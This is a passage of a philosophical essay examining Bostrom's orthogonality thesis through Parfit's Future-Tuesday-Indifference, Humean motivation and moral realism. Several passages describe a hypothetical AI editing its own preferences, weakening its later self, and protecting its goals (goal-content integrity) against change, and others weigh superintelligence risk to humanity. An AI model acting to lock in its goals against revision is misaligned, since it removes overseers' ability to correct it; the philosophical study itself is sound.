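He might be able to make sure by getting the clinic to agree on Monday to refuse any further changes. If arranging this caused him 0.2 units of pain, the whole plan would involve 0.7 units by Monday's standard. This is less than 1, so he would do it and suffer 100.7 units in all. In this example the hedonist who can bind himself has a far more painful week than the naive one because he is better at getting what he wants on Monday.

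The clinic would have to be firm, because on Tuesday he would be desperate to get out of the agreement. Miller and Yampolskiy describe harsher precautions that an artificial general intelligence might take against its later self. It might leave that self with less intelligence, fewer resources or corrupted information, so that following the old plan seemed safest. These methods are dangerous because a weakened agent may make other bad decisions.

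An agent that can edit its own preferences has a neater solution. In Miller and Yampolskiy's example, it can change its rule on Monday so that the number it divides by also includes the days since the edit. On Tuesday it will then divide the $16 by two and the $30 by three, so it still values them at $8 and $10, as it did on Monday, and waits for the $30. The hedonist could similarly change his preferences so that he doesn't mind pain on Tuesdays even while he is feeling it. Bostrom's idea of goal-content integrity also supports this change, because the hedonist's Monday preferences are more likely to be satisfied if he still has them on Tuesday.

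One could object that the hedonist could remove the conflict either by no longer caring about pain during Tuesdays or by starting to care about it in advance. The second change would make him normal, but he never has a reason to make it. From Wednesday to Monday he gives no weight to pain on future Tuesdays, so he would see only a disadvantage in a change that led him to accept more pain on other days to avoid pain on Tuesdays. On a Tuesday he cares about that day's pain, but he still gives no weight to next Tuesday's, and it is too late to change what he decided on Monday.

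Commenters on the forum LessWrong made much the same point in *John Danaher on the Superintelligent Will*, a discussion of Danaher's 2012 post. One argued that the agent would replace itself with a version indifferent to every Tuesday, including the one it was living through. Another noted that causal decision theory, which judges an act by its effects, would never tell the agent to become a normal hedonist, but that some other decision theory might. For example, an agent in pain on a Tuesday might reason that it makes the same decision every Tuesday, so if it were the kind of agent that would reform itself today, it would have done so last week and avoided this pain. Philosophers disagree about whether good decision-makers reason this way, and Bostrom's definition doesn't require it.

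### An agent that never minds

Someone who had never cared about Tuesday pain, even on Tuesdays, would not need to edit anything. On Monday they would move the operation to Tuesday, as the hedonist did. On Tuesday they would count going ahead as 0 and moving it back as 1, so they would go ahead. They would feel 100 units of pain and have no wish to change the plan.

Lattimore and Hutter give an exact condition for avoiding reversals. They consider an agent that adds up its rewards over time and gives each day a weight, which may depend on when it is deciding. Let $d_t^k$ be the weight that the agent gives on day $k$ to what happens on day $t$. They prove that the agent will keep to its plans in every possible environment exactly when, for each $k$, there is a number $\alpha_k$ such that

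$$d_t^k = \alpha_k\, d_t^1 \quad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

This means the weights may all grow or shrink together as time passes, but their proportions must stay the same. Lattimore and Hutter don't discuss Parfit, but we can apply their condition to his hedonist, with Monday as day 1. On Monday his weights for Tuesday and Wednesday are 0 and 1, and on Tuesday they are 1 and 1. No number multiplied by 0 gives 1, so he fails the condition. A person who never minds Tuesday pain has weights of 0 and 1 on both days, which satisfies the condition with $\alpha_2 = 1$.

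Requiring an agent to be consistent over time doesn't restrict which days it may care about at the start, so this condition can't show that Tuesdays matter. An agent could ignore Tuesdays, or every day whose date is a prime number. As long as it went on ignoring them, nobody could exploit it by waiting for it to change its mind.

Planning skill does put pressure on Parfit's hedonist to change, since he will do better if he can prevent the reversal. But the pressure is to give up, if he can, the concern he feels on Tuesdays. The preference that Parfit thought irrational survives and becomes more effective.

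### Danaher's objection

In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, Danaher sets out how a case like Parfit's might support an argument against the orthogonality thesis. The argument is that an intelligent and rational agent could not sustain certain preferences, and that the thesis is false if there are preferences an intelligent agent can't sustain. Bostrom answers by pointing to his definition of intelligence, and Danaher calls this answer "a dubious definitional game".

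Danaher's reason for the charge is that if Parfit's example works, it works precisely because someone with great skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning could not remain indifferent to future Tuesdays. In that case, those skills would remove that indifference, so Bostrom can't escape the example by saying that he is only talking about them.

Danaher doesn't work this out in detail, but suggests that the indifference might be inconsistent with the agent's other desires, its beliefs about its own future existence, or some principle of choice that requires an attachment to one's future self. Danaher also admits that the example may not work, and says that we may not know whether a superintelligence could have this preference until somebody builds one.

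The hedonist's other desires conflict with his indifference only on Tuesdays, and he can deal with that by binding himself in advance or editing his desires. On a Monday, wanting to avoid pain on six days of the week is no more contradictory than wanting to eat meat on six days. His beliefs don't cause a problem either, because Parfit specified that he knows he will be the one in pain. Someone might argue that nobody can really believe this without caring, but that would be a claim about how beliefs motivate people, which skill at planning doesn't settle.

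A principle requiring attachment to one's future self belongs to thick rationality because it concerns what an agent should care about. The hedonist certainly violates it, but an agent can predict what will happen on Tuesday and find the most effective means to its ends without it.

One of the commenters in *John Danaher on the Superintelligent Will* suggested that the hedonist makes an arithmetic mistake by forgetting to include Tuesdays when he calculates an option's expected utility. This would be a good objection to someone whose utility function gave weight to Tuesdays and who left them out by accident. But on Monday, the hedonist's utility function gives Tuesdays zero weight, so his total is correct without them.

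So Danaher's explanation of why the example might work seems mistaken, at least for an agent that can bind itself or that never minds Tuesday pain. But the complaint about Bostrom's argument is partly fair. Bostrom says the hedonist "could have" impeccable instrumental rationality but doesn't show how. A naive hedonist doesn't have it, and Bostrom doesn't mention the reversal, which is the most obvious reason to doubt him.

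The usual defence of Bostrom is that a writer may define a word to suit a purpose. Seismologists, for example, can legitimately measure an earthquake by the energy it releases, even though this leaves out how much suffering it caused. Bostrom wants to predict what powerful systems will do, so he has a reason to pick out the skills that make them powerful. Danaher is more sympathetic to this approach in a later discussion, *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), which places Bostrom's definition close to the economists' idea of rationality. On that idea, a person who longs to count all the blades of grass in the world may be as rational as anyone else.

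*Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* doesn't repeat the charge of a definitional game. It ends by recommending that people proceed "as if" the orthogonality thesis were true, because the philosophical objections are uncertain and the risks are large. This caution is sensible, but it gives no further reason to think the thesis is true.

The appeal to purpose justifies Bostrom's definition of intelligence, but it can't show that the skills he defines are compatible with every preference. If planning skill destroyed Future-Tuesday-Indifference, his definition would strengthen the objection, because he defines intelligence as planning skill. Bostrom can answer the objection because a planner can keep the preference, and this is true whatever anyone calls intelligence.

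A critic could avoid that result by adding reflection to the list of skills. Chappell (2007), in *Examples of Irrational Desires*, calls the hedonist's preference irrational because it is ad hoc and treats like cases differently. A more coherent set of desires would value pleasure on a future Tuesday as much as on any other day. This seems to me the best argument that reflection would remove the preference, because people do revise their values this way. Someone who gives to one charity and ignores another just like it may feel uncomfortable when a friend points this out, and start giving to both.

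But the comparison will move the hedonist only if he wants his preferences to be uniform. A good predictor will notice that pain feels the same on Tuesday as on Wednesday, but Parfit's hedonist already knows this. Bostrom allows that an agent might simplify its goals to save storage space if the discarded part would rarely matter. An exception for Tuesdays uses little memory and matters every week, so the hedonist has no such reason to drop it. Chappell's argument therefore supports the view that the preference is irrational in the thick sense, but it counts against Bostrom's thesis only if skill at planning includes treating like cases alike.

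### Street's defence of the eccentric

The philosopher Sharon Street goes further than Bostrom and denies that the preference has to be irrational. Her *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) is about what its subtitle calls "ideally coherent eccentrics", people whose values are very strange but fit together perfectly. Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) reports her argument and replies to it.

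According to Chappell, Street separates two versions of the case. In one, the hedonist's preferences change at midnight, as in Parfit's description. His earlier selves plot to make the Tuesday self suffer, and the Tuesday self tries to undo the plot, almost as if a new person took over the body once a week. In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to Tuesday pain all the time, even on Tuesdays. Street asks readers to imagine his life in detail. When Tuesday's pain comes, Indy stays calm, like a Buddhist monk who can distance himself from the pain of hot coals. He has the sensation but doesn't suffer from it in the ordinary way, and his choice no longer looks so obviously irrational.

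Chappell objects that this changes the example. Parfit's hedonist is supposed to disregard pain just because it falls on a Tuesday, even though it is as bad then as on any other day. If pain doesn't make Indy suffer on Tuesdays, he has an ordinary reason to schedule it for Tuesdays, as a patient has a reason to schedule dental work for when the anaesthetic is working. Indy's detachment doesn't depend on knowing the date. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it was Tuesday.

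To separate the two motives, Chappell has Indy choose between intense suffering on Tuesday and moderate suffering on Wednesday. A machine would cause the suffering, and on Tuesday it would, if necessary, make him believe that it is Wednesday so that he can't detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he really is indifferent, but his calm no longer makes the choice look reasonable. Chappell concludes that genuine Future-Tuesday-Indifference seems as irrational as ever.

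This is a strong reply to the argument from Indy's calm. It is weaker against the more general idea that perfectly coherent values can't be mistaken, because it relies on the intuition that choosing the worse suffering is irrational. Someone who thinks reasons depend entirely on a person's own values may not trust that intuition. Street's defence is therefore unlikely to persuade a realist who shares Parfit's view of the hedonist.

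Bostrom's use of the example requires only that Indy be a coherent planner with a terrible preference, and he is one even if Chappell is right that choosing the intense suffering on Tuesday is irrational. Indy has correctly predicted what the machine will do to him and how it will feel, and has chosen the option he prefers. When the machine deceives him about the date, he may struggle to escape, but only because he is wrong about what day it is, not because his values have changed.

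The dispute about Indy's suffering also depends on his ability to feel pain, but Bostrom's thesis covers machines that may feel nothing. A paperclip maximiser might want as many paperclips as possible to exist on every day except Tuesday. On a Tuesday, it would melt down its whole stock if this gave it one extra paperclip on Wednesday. It would need to predict and plan as well as any other paperclip maximiser, and nobody could exploit it by waiting until Tuesday, because its preferences would be the same when Tuesday came.

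## Why the thesis does not need Hume's theory of motivation

Parfit's hedonist can keep his senseless preference because good planning gives him no reason to drop it. A moral realist expects the pressure on a bad goal to come from the agent's beliefs instead. Suppose a paperclip maximiser studies cities because it wants their steel, and comes to believe that destroying a city is wrong. If that belief can motivate the machine by itself, greater intelligence has given it a motive that nobody programmed, and perhaps a new final goal.

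On Hume's theory, the machine's moral belief couldn't make it want to spare the city, because a belief only helps an agent satisfy desires it already has. The machine might use the belief to predict which humans will resist. No other belief could create a new desire either, so learning alone would never give the machine a new final goal.

Bostrom mentions this support in a few sentences, with a footnote citing defences of Hume by Michael Smith, David Lewis and Neil Sinhababu, and then says that his thesis doesn't presuppose Hume's theory. Some later writers on AI safety have been less careful. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) goes straight from Hume's view that nobody can rationally derive a passion to the conclusion that an artificial general intelligence will use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than decide that they are pointless.

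Hume's theory has to be fairly strong to support that conclusion. Sinhababu (2009), in *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, divides it into two claims. The first is that action always requires a desire, and no other mental state except a belief about how to satisfy it. The second is that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. Bostrom would need both to block the objection. If beliefs could cause actions without a desire, the maximiser's moral belief might stop it directly. If reasoning could create desires out of beliefs alone, the maximiser might come to want to spare the city because it believes that a fully rational agent would want to.

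Smith came to hold a view of the latter kind. *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (Smith 1987), which Bostrom cites, argued that having a motive means having a goal, and that only desires can give someone a goal. A belief that doesn't match the world is mistaken, whereas a person with an unmet desire has a reason to change the world. But in *A Treatise of Humean Nature* (2008), Sinhababu points out that Smith's later book *The Moral Problem* doesn't restrict where desires come from. Smith thinks that people often acquire a desire because they believe they would have it if they were fully rational. So one of the three philosophers in Bostrom's footnote ended up with a theory that is still called Humean but allows the objection.

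### Sinhababu's argument from simplicity

Sinhababu defends the stronger theory with the case of a teacher who has promised to return some papers the next morning. When friends come by on their way to a party, the teacher stays to mark the papers and says, "I'm doing what I have to do, not what I want to do." Opponents of Hume take the remark literally and say that the teacher's belief about the obligation supplies the motive, which is why the obligation feels so different from a desire.

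Sinhababu answers that there are two kinds of desire, which feel different. A positive desire brings delight when people expect to satisfy it and disappointment when they don't. An aversion brings relief or anxiety instead. The teacher has a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to breaking promises, so the party seems exciting and facing the students empty-handed seems dreadful.

Everyone has to accept that aversions exist, because someone surrounded by bees feels anxiety and moves away, and no moral belief explains that. A Humean can also use aversion to explain the case of the papers. An opponent could say that a moral belief explains the dread in that case just as well, but would then need a second source of motivation in addition to aversion. Sinhababu concludes that the Humean theory is simpler and that this is a reason to accept it.

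This is a good argument about teachers, but it is less useful for machines, which might feel neither anxiety nor delight, and Sinhababu doesn't extend it to them. He defends the theory only as a truth about human beings, and says in a footnote that it is not a necessary truth. There could be nonhuman agents whose moral beliefs alone motivate them, and Sinhababu's argument can't rule out that the paperclip maximiser is one of them.

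### Lewis's proof

Lewis's argument doesn't depend on human feelings. In *Desire as belief* (1999), a reprint of the 1988 paper that Bostrom cites, Lewis imagines a department choosing between Neiss, an affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis argues that wanting to hire the best candidate is also a desire, though a cold one, so the case only looks like a belief defeating a desire.

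An opponent might then say that a cold desire is nothing more than a belief about what is good. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, explain how Lewis made this idea precise and refuted it. Let $V(A)$ be how much an agent wants $A$ to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and let $C(G_A)$ be the agent's confidence that $A$ is good. The opponent's claim is that, whatever the agent's degrees of belief,

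$$V(A) = C(G_A).$$

$V(A)$ is already an estimate of how good things would be if $A$ were true, so learning that $A$ is true leaves it unchanged. But the agent's confidence in $G_A$ changes from $C(G_A)$ to $C(G_A \mid A)$, its earlier confidence in $G_A$ on the supposition that $A$ is true. The equation can hold both before and after only if $C(G_A)$ and $C(G_A \mid A)$ are always equal.

Your confidence that an outcome would be good can depend on whether it happens. Suppose you think Meane has an even chance of getting a job that will otherwise go to Neiss, and you are 60% confident that hiring Meane would be good, whoever actually gets it. You then learn something that raises this confidence to 80% if Neiss gets the job but leaves it at 60% if Meane does. Your overall confidence is now 70%, so according to the equation you want Meane hired to degree 0.7. If you then hear that Meane has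 got the job, the equation gives 0.6, although this news shouldn't have changed how much you want it.

Lewis said he was answering only "one sort of opponent". Hájek and Pettit point out that his proof keeps the proposition $G_A$ fixed while the agent's beliefs change. If what counts as good depends partly on the agent's own state of mind, the equation can still hold. This is little help to a realist who thinks moral facts are the same for everyone. *Desire Expectation Invariance* defends a different connection, Desire-as-Expectation, and shows that it is consistent with the standard theory of rational belief and choice. The objection to Bostrom also needs much less than Lewis's equation. Moral beliefs must bring some motivation, but the amount doesn't have to match the agent's confidence.

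*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) criticises the whole framework on the ground that classical decision theory assumes that an agent's knowledge and values are independent. This is partly right. The theory does represent beliefs and desires by separate functions, but that alone doesn't rule out a connection between them, which is why Lewis needed a proof to argue against one.

Philosophers still disagree about Hume's theory, so Bostrom was wise not to depend on it. In *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), Pettit judged that the arguments in Smith's paper from the same year wouldn't settle the issue. Rosati called the Humean view dominant in 2006, but according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of Sinhababu's later book, *Humean Nature*, the days when it was the standard theory are "long gone".

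### Danaher's premises

Danaher's reconstruction of the motivating-belief objection makes it easier to see what Bostrom can deny if Hume is wrong. The objection was that more intelligent agents have more accurate beliefs, and that accurate moral beliefs motivate agents and forbid some final goals. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, Danaher also includes the intermediate step that greater intelligence makes an agent more likely to do what morality requires.

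Danaher thinks the premise about accuracy is close to true by definition, since an agent must get the facts right to reason well about means. It also seems to Danaher that moral beliefs forbid some goals by the nature of morality, unless the truth about morality is that everything is permitted. The "obvious flaw" is the premise that accurate moral beliefs motivate agents, which Humeans reject.

The inferences also have gaps. The intermediate step moves from having a motive to acting on it, but people often have motives they don't act on. The conclusion moves from how an agent acts to which goals it has, but a gambler who stays out of casinos because he believes gambling is wrong may still want to gamble for its own sake. So even a reader who thinks that moral beliefs motivate needs a further premise to reach the conclusion.

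Bostrom thinks any of three possibilities would preserve the thesis even if beliefs can motivate without desires. An agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override its motivating beliefs. It might be extremely intelligent without acquiring such beliefs. Or it might be so alien that it has nothing clearly like a belief or a desire.

### A desire strong enough to win

Suppose the paperclip maximiser's moral belief gives it a weak motive to spare the city, and its desire for paperclips is a hundred times stronger. It will destroy the city. This possibility fits better as an objection to the step from motive to action than to the premise that moral beliefs motivate, which is where Danaher tentatively places it. The belief does motivate the machine, but too weakly to change what it does.

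Danaher doubts that this is possible. If moral beliefs motivate at all, they should motivate very strongly, since a belief is moral partly because it gives a person "a decisive reason" to do or not do something. Danaher repeats the point in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, where he expects a staunch realist to say that moral beliefs would overwhelm the machine's supposed final goals.

A "decisive" reason can mean one that settles what someone ought to do or one that settles what they actually do, and a reason that does the first may not do the second. Someone can believe that they have a decisive reason to tell a friend the truth, and lie anyway because the truth is embarrassing. Few opponents of Hume would deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes philosophers who think that judging something good is a psychological state distinct from desire that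 can also lead to action. The two states can then conflict, and nothing in this view guarantees which one the person will act on. Rosati's remark that philosophers now reject Plato's idea that moral knowledge overrides all other motives also counts against Danaher on this point.

A realist could answer that people lie because they are weak or frightened, and that a superintelligence would be neither. But then the moral belief prevails because of an extra requirement, part of thick rationality, that a rational agent does what it judges it ought to do. A machine can meet Bostrom's standard of intelligence without meeting this requirement, by acting on its strongest motive and choosing effective means to it. So Danaher's criticism, as it stands, doesn't rule out an overriding desire.

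Smith's version of Hume raises a more serious problem. Smith thinks that reflection on whether a desire is justified can destroy it. A smoker may believe that smoking is stupid and still crave cigarettes, and the craving can outweigh the belief. But some smokers think about it for long enough that they stop wanting to smoke. If so, a desire's strength doesn't protect it, because the belief removes the desire instead of competing with it. Bostrom needs the maximiser's desire for paperclips to be both overriding and stable under any amount of reflection.

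Bostrom could appeal to goal-content integrity, since an agent ruled by its desire for paperclips has strong reason to protect that desire. But an agent can only protect a goal from threats it anticipates, and a change of mind brought about by reasoning may be hard to foresee. Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), which defends Bostrom, relies at one point on the possibility of stable final goals. It acknowledges "a bit of circularity" in this, because that possibility is part of the theory it is defending and would be in doubt if the right moral realism were true. Bostrom's appeal to an overriding desire has a similar weakness, since it answers the view that moral insight adds a motive but only assumes that moral insight won't dissolve the desire itself.

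### Intelligence without the beliefs

Bostrom next suggests that "arbitrarily high intelligence" might not require an agent to have moral beliefs, even if such beliefs would motivate any agent that had them. The paperclip maximiser might know all of chemistry, and know exactly which acts humans call wrong, without believing that anything is wrong. Greater intelligence could then bring more accurate beliefs about steel without bringing more accurate moral beliefs. Danaher was dismissive of the idea in 2012 but by 2014 considered it harder to defeat than the appeal to an overriding desire.

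### A mind with neither beliefs nor desires

The objection is about beliefs, so it would not apply to a mind without them. Bostrom suggests that someone might be able to build a highly intelligent "optimization process" with no clear functional analogues of human beliefs and desires. He adds that the thesis would be true if builders could make such a system pursue any final goal.

Danaher rightly complains that this addition is little more than a restatement of the orthogonality thesis. If someone can build a system of any intelligence and make it pursue any goal, the thesis is true whether or not the system is alien. The alien constitution is useful only because it removes the beliefs that were supposed to threaten the thesis. It gives no reason to think that the remaining goals are unrestricted, since alien minds above some level of intelligence might all want the same thing for a reason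 unrelated to belief.

It isn't clear that such a mind is possible, either. Intelligence in Bostrom's sense includes prediction and planning. A system that predicts must have some internal state that varies with how the world is, and one that plans must favour some outcomes over others. Those states function much like beliefs and desires. Natural selection is a better example of something that produces clever designs without either, but it doesn't predict or plan, so it isn't intelligent by Bostrom's definition. Danaher later wrote that such a mind is hard to imagine, partly because "functional analogue" is a vague phrase, but added, "I guess it is possible".

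A defender of the thesis can improve on Bostrom's argument by describing how to build an agent with a given goal. *Informal Safety Guarantees for Simulated Optimizers Through Extrapolation from Partial Simulations* (2024) quotes such a description from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. If a system can answer the factual question of which actions would lead to how many paperclips, an engineer can connect its answers to its motors and get an agent that seeks paperclips. The engineer can make the agent more intelligent by improving the answers, or change its goal by asking about staples instead.

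This argument starts from something less controversial, the ability to answer factual questions, and shows how to get a goal-seeking agent from it, so it isn't a restatement. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* similarly says that defenders mean orthogonality to be true in practice, not by a sneaky definition of "optimization problem". But Yudkowsky's machine has a familiar structure. Its answers work like beliefs, and the connection to the motors works like a desire. The machine might also be able to answer "Would this be wrong?", but that answer wouldn't reach the motors.

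An opponent of Hume may say that an answer with no effect on what the machine does isn't a real moral belief. The machine would then be an example of Bostrom's other possibility, great intelligence without moral beliefs. A stronger objection is that a machine this intelligent could not keep its moral answers from affecting its choices, and the recipe doesn't rule that out.

### How little the thesis requires

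Bostrom shows only conditionally that the thesis could be true even if Hume's theory is false. He writes that it "would suffice to assume" an overriding desire, and introduces the other two possibilities with "if". He doesn't argue for any of the three. The alien mind looks the least promising, and the overriding desire is plausible only if reflection can't remove it. His case therefore depends heavily on the possibility that a very intelligent agent could lack the relevant beliefs.

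He could also have made a simpler argument. Hume's theory, in its most ambitious form, is about all possible agents, but the orthogonality thesis requires only that at least one agent be possible for each combination of intelligence level and goal. Sinhababu's modest version of the theory would be a good start. If it is true, human beliefs never move people without a desire, so minds that work this way are possible at least at the human level. Yudkowsky's recipe suggests how engineers might build more intelligent ones.

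Refuting Bostrom's thesis is harder than refuting Hume's theory. Showing that a moral belief alone once made a teacher stay and mark papers would refute Hume's theory, even as an account of human motivation. But a paperclip maximiser might never form a moral belief, or might form one and not act on it. To refute Bostrom as well, an opponent would have to show that every sufficiently intelligent mind must acquire moral beliefs and that those beliefs must override or eliminate any conflicting goal.

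## Whether an intelligent agent could miss objective moral facts

In reply to moral realists, Bostrom writes that the orthogonality thesis "could still be true" even if moral facts are objective, every fully rational agent would grasp them, and they necessarily motivate anyone who fully comprehends them. An agent might have "impeccable instrumental rationality" but lack another faculty that belongs to rationality proper, or "some faculty required for the full comprehension of the objective moral facts".

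Philosophers have long argued about whether moral knowledge can motivate by itself. Bostrom lets the realist assume that it does, so the realist mainly still has to show that a sufficiently intelligent agent would have that knowledge.

Bostrom supposes only that fully rational agents would comprehend objective moral facts, and he has just used Parfit's hedonist to separate rationality from intelligence. A deaf acoustician may illustrate what he has in mind. She can design superb concert halls and predict, from a score and a record of past audiences, which passage will make people cry. Her reasoning is excellent, but she doesn't know what the music sounds like because she can't hear it. Bostrom doesn't say what the moral counterpart of hearing would be, though it might be sympathy, the ability to suffer, or some kind of moral intuition. His argument requires only that an agent could be instrumentally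 rational without it.

An agent that lacked only willpower could still comprehend the moral facts, and on Bostrom's supposition it would then have a motive to act on them, even if weakness of will stopped it from acting. The agent would have no such motive only if it lacked something that comprehension depends on.

Bostrom concedes only that moral facts might motivate an agent that fully comprehends them. A superintelligence could read in an encyclopedia that cruelty is wrong, and have good evidence that the encyclopedia is reliable, without fully comprehending the fact. So a realist can't answer Bostrom by saying that the machine could look it up. But if an agent counts as fully comprehending a moral fact only once the fact motivates it, the concession is trivially true. An agent could then know everything that a philosopher could teach it about ethics and still lack full comprehension.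 The concession is interesting only if there is some way to tell that an agent comprehends a moral fact without checking whether the fact motivates it.

### The four links

To refute the thesis by way of moral knowledge, a realist needs a chain with four links:

1. There are objective moral facts.
2. Any agent with enough instrumental rationality will grasp them.
3. Any agent that grasps them will have a motive to act on them.
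4. That motive will prevail over the agent's other goals.

The last three have to hold for every possible agent above some level of intelligence, because a single exception would be a highly intelligent agent with a bad goal. Bostrom grants for the sake of argument that there are moral facts and that grasping them motivates. He doesn't discuss here whether the moral motive would prevail, though he tried to show earlier that it might not, by suggesting that an agent could have an overriding desire. He instead denies the link from instrumental rationality to moral knowledge. Arbital likewise explains that the orthogonality thesis is not a claim that moral relativism is true, so defenders of the thesis can accept that there are moral facts.

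The mathematician Olle Häggström describes a similar chain in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* and calls it the "Moral Realism Tall Order". It combines moral realism, moral cognitivism and moral internalism. Häggström uses "cognitivism" to mean that any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what the true morality is. Philosophers usually use the word for the view that moral judgments are beliefs, which leaves open whether anyone's moral beliefs are true. Häggström also uses an unusually strong form of internalism, in which an agent that knows what is right is compelled to do it.

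| Link | Bostrom's reply to the realist | Häggström's Tall Order |
|---|---|---|
| Moral facts exist | Grants it | Realism |
| Enough instrumental rationality guarantees grasping them | Denies that it must hold | Cognitivism |
| Grasping them motivates | Grants it | Internalism |
| The motive prevails | Doesn't discuss it here | Internalism |

Being able to learn something doesn't guarantee learning it, just as most adults could learn Finnish but don't. Häggström defines the Tall Order as the combination of views that would force a superintelligence to act morally, so it has to include a guarantee that the machine actually learns the moral facts.

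Häggström also distinguishes between an agent's ability to consider whether an idea is true and its ability to conclude that it is. A superintelligence can consider whatever humans can, including whether killing everyone would be bad. But greater intelligence makes an agent less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. If there are no moral facts, a superintelligence might reject objective morality because of its intelligence. Danaher similarly suggests that if nihilism is true, and becomes more obvious as intelligence increases, no goal would be beyond question for a very intelligent agent, and reason would not require it to have any particular goal.

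Suppose that there are moral facts, and that a machine's only goal is to win at the board game Go. It could work out that killing all humans would break the Ten Commandments or reduce the world's balance of pleasure over suffering. Häggström expects it to answer "so what", because it cares only about Go. For the Tall Order to hold, the machine would have to learn that one of these standards is the objectively true morality, and decide against killing humans for that reason.

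Häggström concedes that if the Tall Order holds, the argument that superintelligence threatens humanity fails. He is sceptical of the Tall Order but thinks everyone should give it some probability, which lowers the estimated risk without removing it. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the Tall Order holds, and a 10% chance that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity if it doesn't. If a moral superintelligence would be harmless, the total risk is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8%.

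A machine that acted on the true morality might still be harmful, though. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers whether the true morality might be to maximise pleasure. Häggström points out that a machine acting on this would convert all available matter, including human brains, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. If there were a one in four chance that the true morality required something like this, the Tall Order would add 0.2 × 0.25, or 5 percentage points, bringing the total risk to 13%, compared with 10% without the Tall Order. Lu (2026) has a similar worry in *Meta-ethics and AI*. Lu thinks a superintelligence is much more likely than humans to discover any moral facts that exist, but that its goals might then be as alien as "galactic stabilisation". Häggström therefore concedes slightly too much, because people might still die even if the Tall Order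 were true and the orthogonality thesis false.

### Danaher on accurate beliefs

Bostrom's reply to the moral realist works only if an agent can be instrumentally rational without moral knowledge. In *Bostrom on Superintelligence and Orthogonality*, Danaher holds that accurate belief is part of intelligence, which seems to leave little room for such an agent.

But Danaher's premise covers moral beliefs as well as scientific ones. An intelligent agent can be expected to have accurate scientific beliefs because errors in them would spoil its plans. Anyone who extends the premise to morality has to explain what a moral error would spoil.

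*If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, a forum post, argues that intelligent agents tend towards a comprehensive understanding of reality. If realism is true, moral facts are an important part of that reality, so the post concludes that intelligent agents tend to have true moral beliefs. This is a reasonable first guess, but an agent can be right more often overall without being right about every subject. A student's average can rise while their music marks stay terrible, particularly if they have no use for music. Whether a paperclip maximiser has any use for knowing moral facts depends on whether those facts help to explain what happens.

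### If moral facts explain events

Some realists think moral facts help an agent predict events. Naturalistic realists, as Lu describes them, identify moral facts with natural properties that people can discover. Suppose that injustice in a mine consists in the workers bearing the costs while others take the gains and nobody can refuse. Unjust mines would then have more strikes. A machine that wants a steady supply of ore would have a good reason to learn which mines are unjust, because it could predict strikes without following every quarrel between a miner and a foreman. Similarly, an engineer can use the temperature of a gas to predict its pressure without following every molecule.

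Danaher's point holds in this case, and Bostrom's denial looks much weaker, because the agent would discover some moral facts just by being good at prediction.

But the machine would learn about injustice only as a cause of strikes. It might call the property "strike risk" and never connect it with right and wrong, just as someone can know that a jar contains sodium chloride without knowing that it contains salt. The realist then has to decide whether the machine fully comprehends the moral fact. If it does, tracking strike risk should make it want to treat miners fairly, and it's hard to see why it would. A cruel landlord may know exactly how much hunger villagers will tolerate before they revolt. If the machine doesn't fully comprehend the fact, then full comprehension involves seeing that injustice matters, and the machine can predict strikes without seeing that.

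If a realist holds that moral facts are ordinary enough for any good predictor to find, it becomes less plausible that finding them changes what the predictor wants. The same problem arises in Häggström's example, where the machine easily works out how killing everyone would affect the balance of pleasure, but carries on anyway.

Critics of the thesis on online forums make a more specific argument. Humans would resist a machine that tried to turn the world into paperclips, so the machine has to predict what they will do. Human behaviour depends on moral truths, so the machine must learn them, at least implicitly. If these truths motivate anyone who learns them, as Bostrom allows, the machine will change its plans.

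If this argument is right, a very large region of Bostrom's graph of intelligence against goals would be empty. A superintelligence could still count the sand on an uninhabited planet, but it couldn't have goals that were bad for people, which are the ones people worry about. The argument is also better than a general appeal to understanding reality, because it gives a reason why this particular machine couldn't risk staying ignorant. The truth would then lie somewhere between Bostrom's thesis and the Tall Order. Häggström credits Armstrong with the idea that such intermediate positions exist. If an agent's goals can shift as it reflects, almost any goal is a possible stopping point under the orthogonality thesis and only one is under the Tall Order, but the number could also be somewhere in between.

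Language models provide some support for the inference that an agent able to predict people would also know about morality. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who say that these models consistently show a high degree of moral understanding. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, a model that learns to imitate human arguments also learns the values implicit in them, so the supposed independence of knowledge and values doesn't apply to such models. That is a fair description of how these models acquire their values, and it is a reason to doubt that a machine trained on human writing would be ignorant of human morality.

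A model that can predict moral judgments hasn't necessarily learned objective moral facts. If it were trained only on the letters of slaveholders, it would learn to predict what slaveholders approved of. People act on what they believe is right, even when they are mistaken, so a machine can predict them by knowing their moral beliefs without sharing them, just as an atheist historian can work out when a medieval village would have fasted. Knowing whether those beliefs are true would improve its predictions only if their truth helped explain why people hold them. Perhaps people turned against slavery partly because slavery was wrong. In that case, a machine planning centuries ahead could forecast changes in opinion better if it knew which changes were improvements. This helps the realist's case only modestly, because the machine could also base its forecasts on trade, literacy and the growth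 of protest movements.

The critics themselves also admit that the machine needn't understand people if its project is too small for them to notice or so remote that they notice too late, or if the machine is so powerful that their resistance makes no difference. Many people imagine a superintelligence as having that much power. Bostrom adds that an agent with reliable expert advice may have little need for knowledge of its own. A maximiser could use a separate forecasting system to predict how people would react, without understanding them itself.

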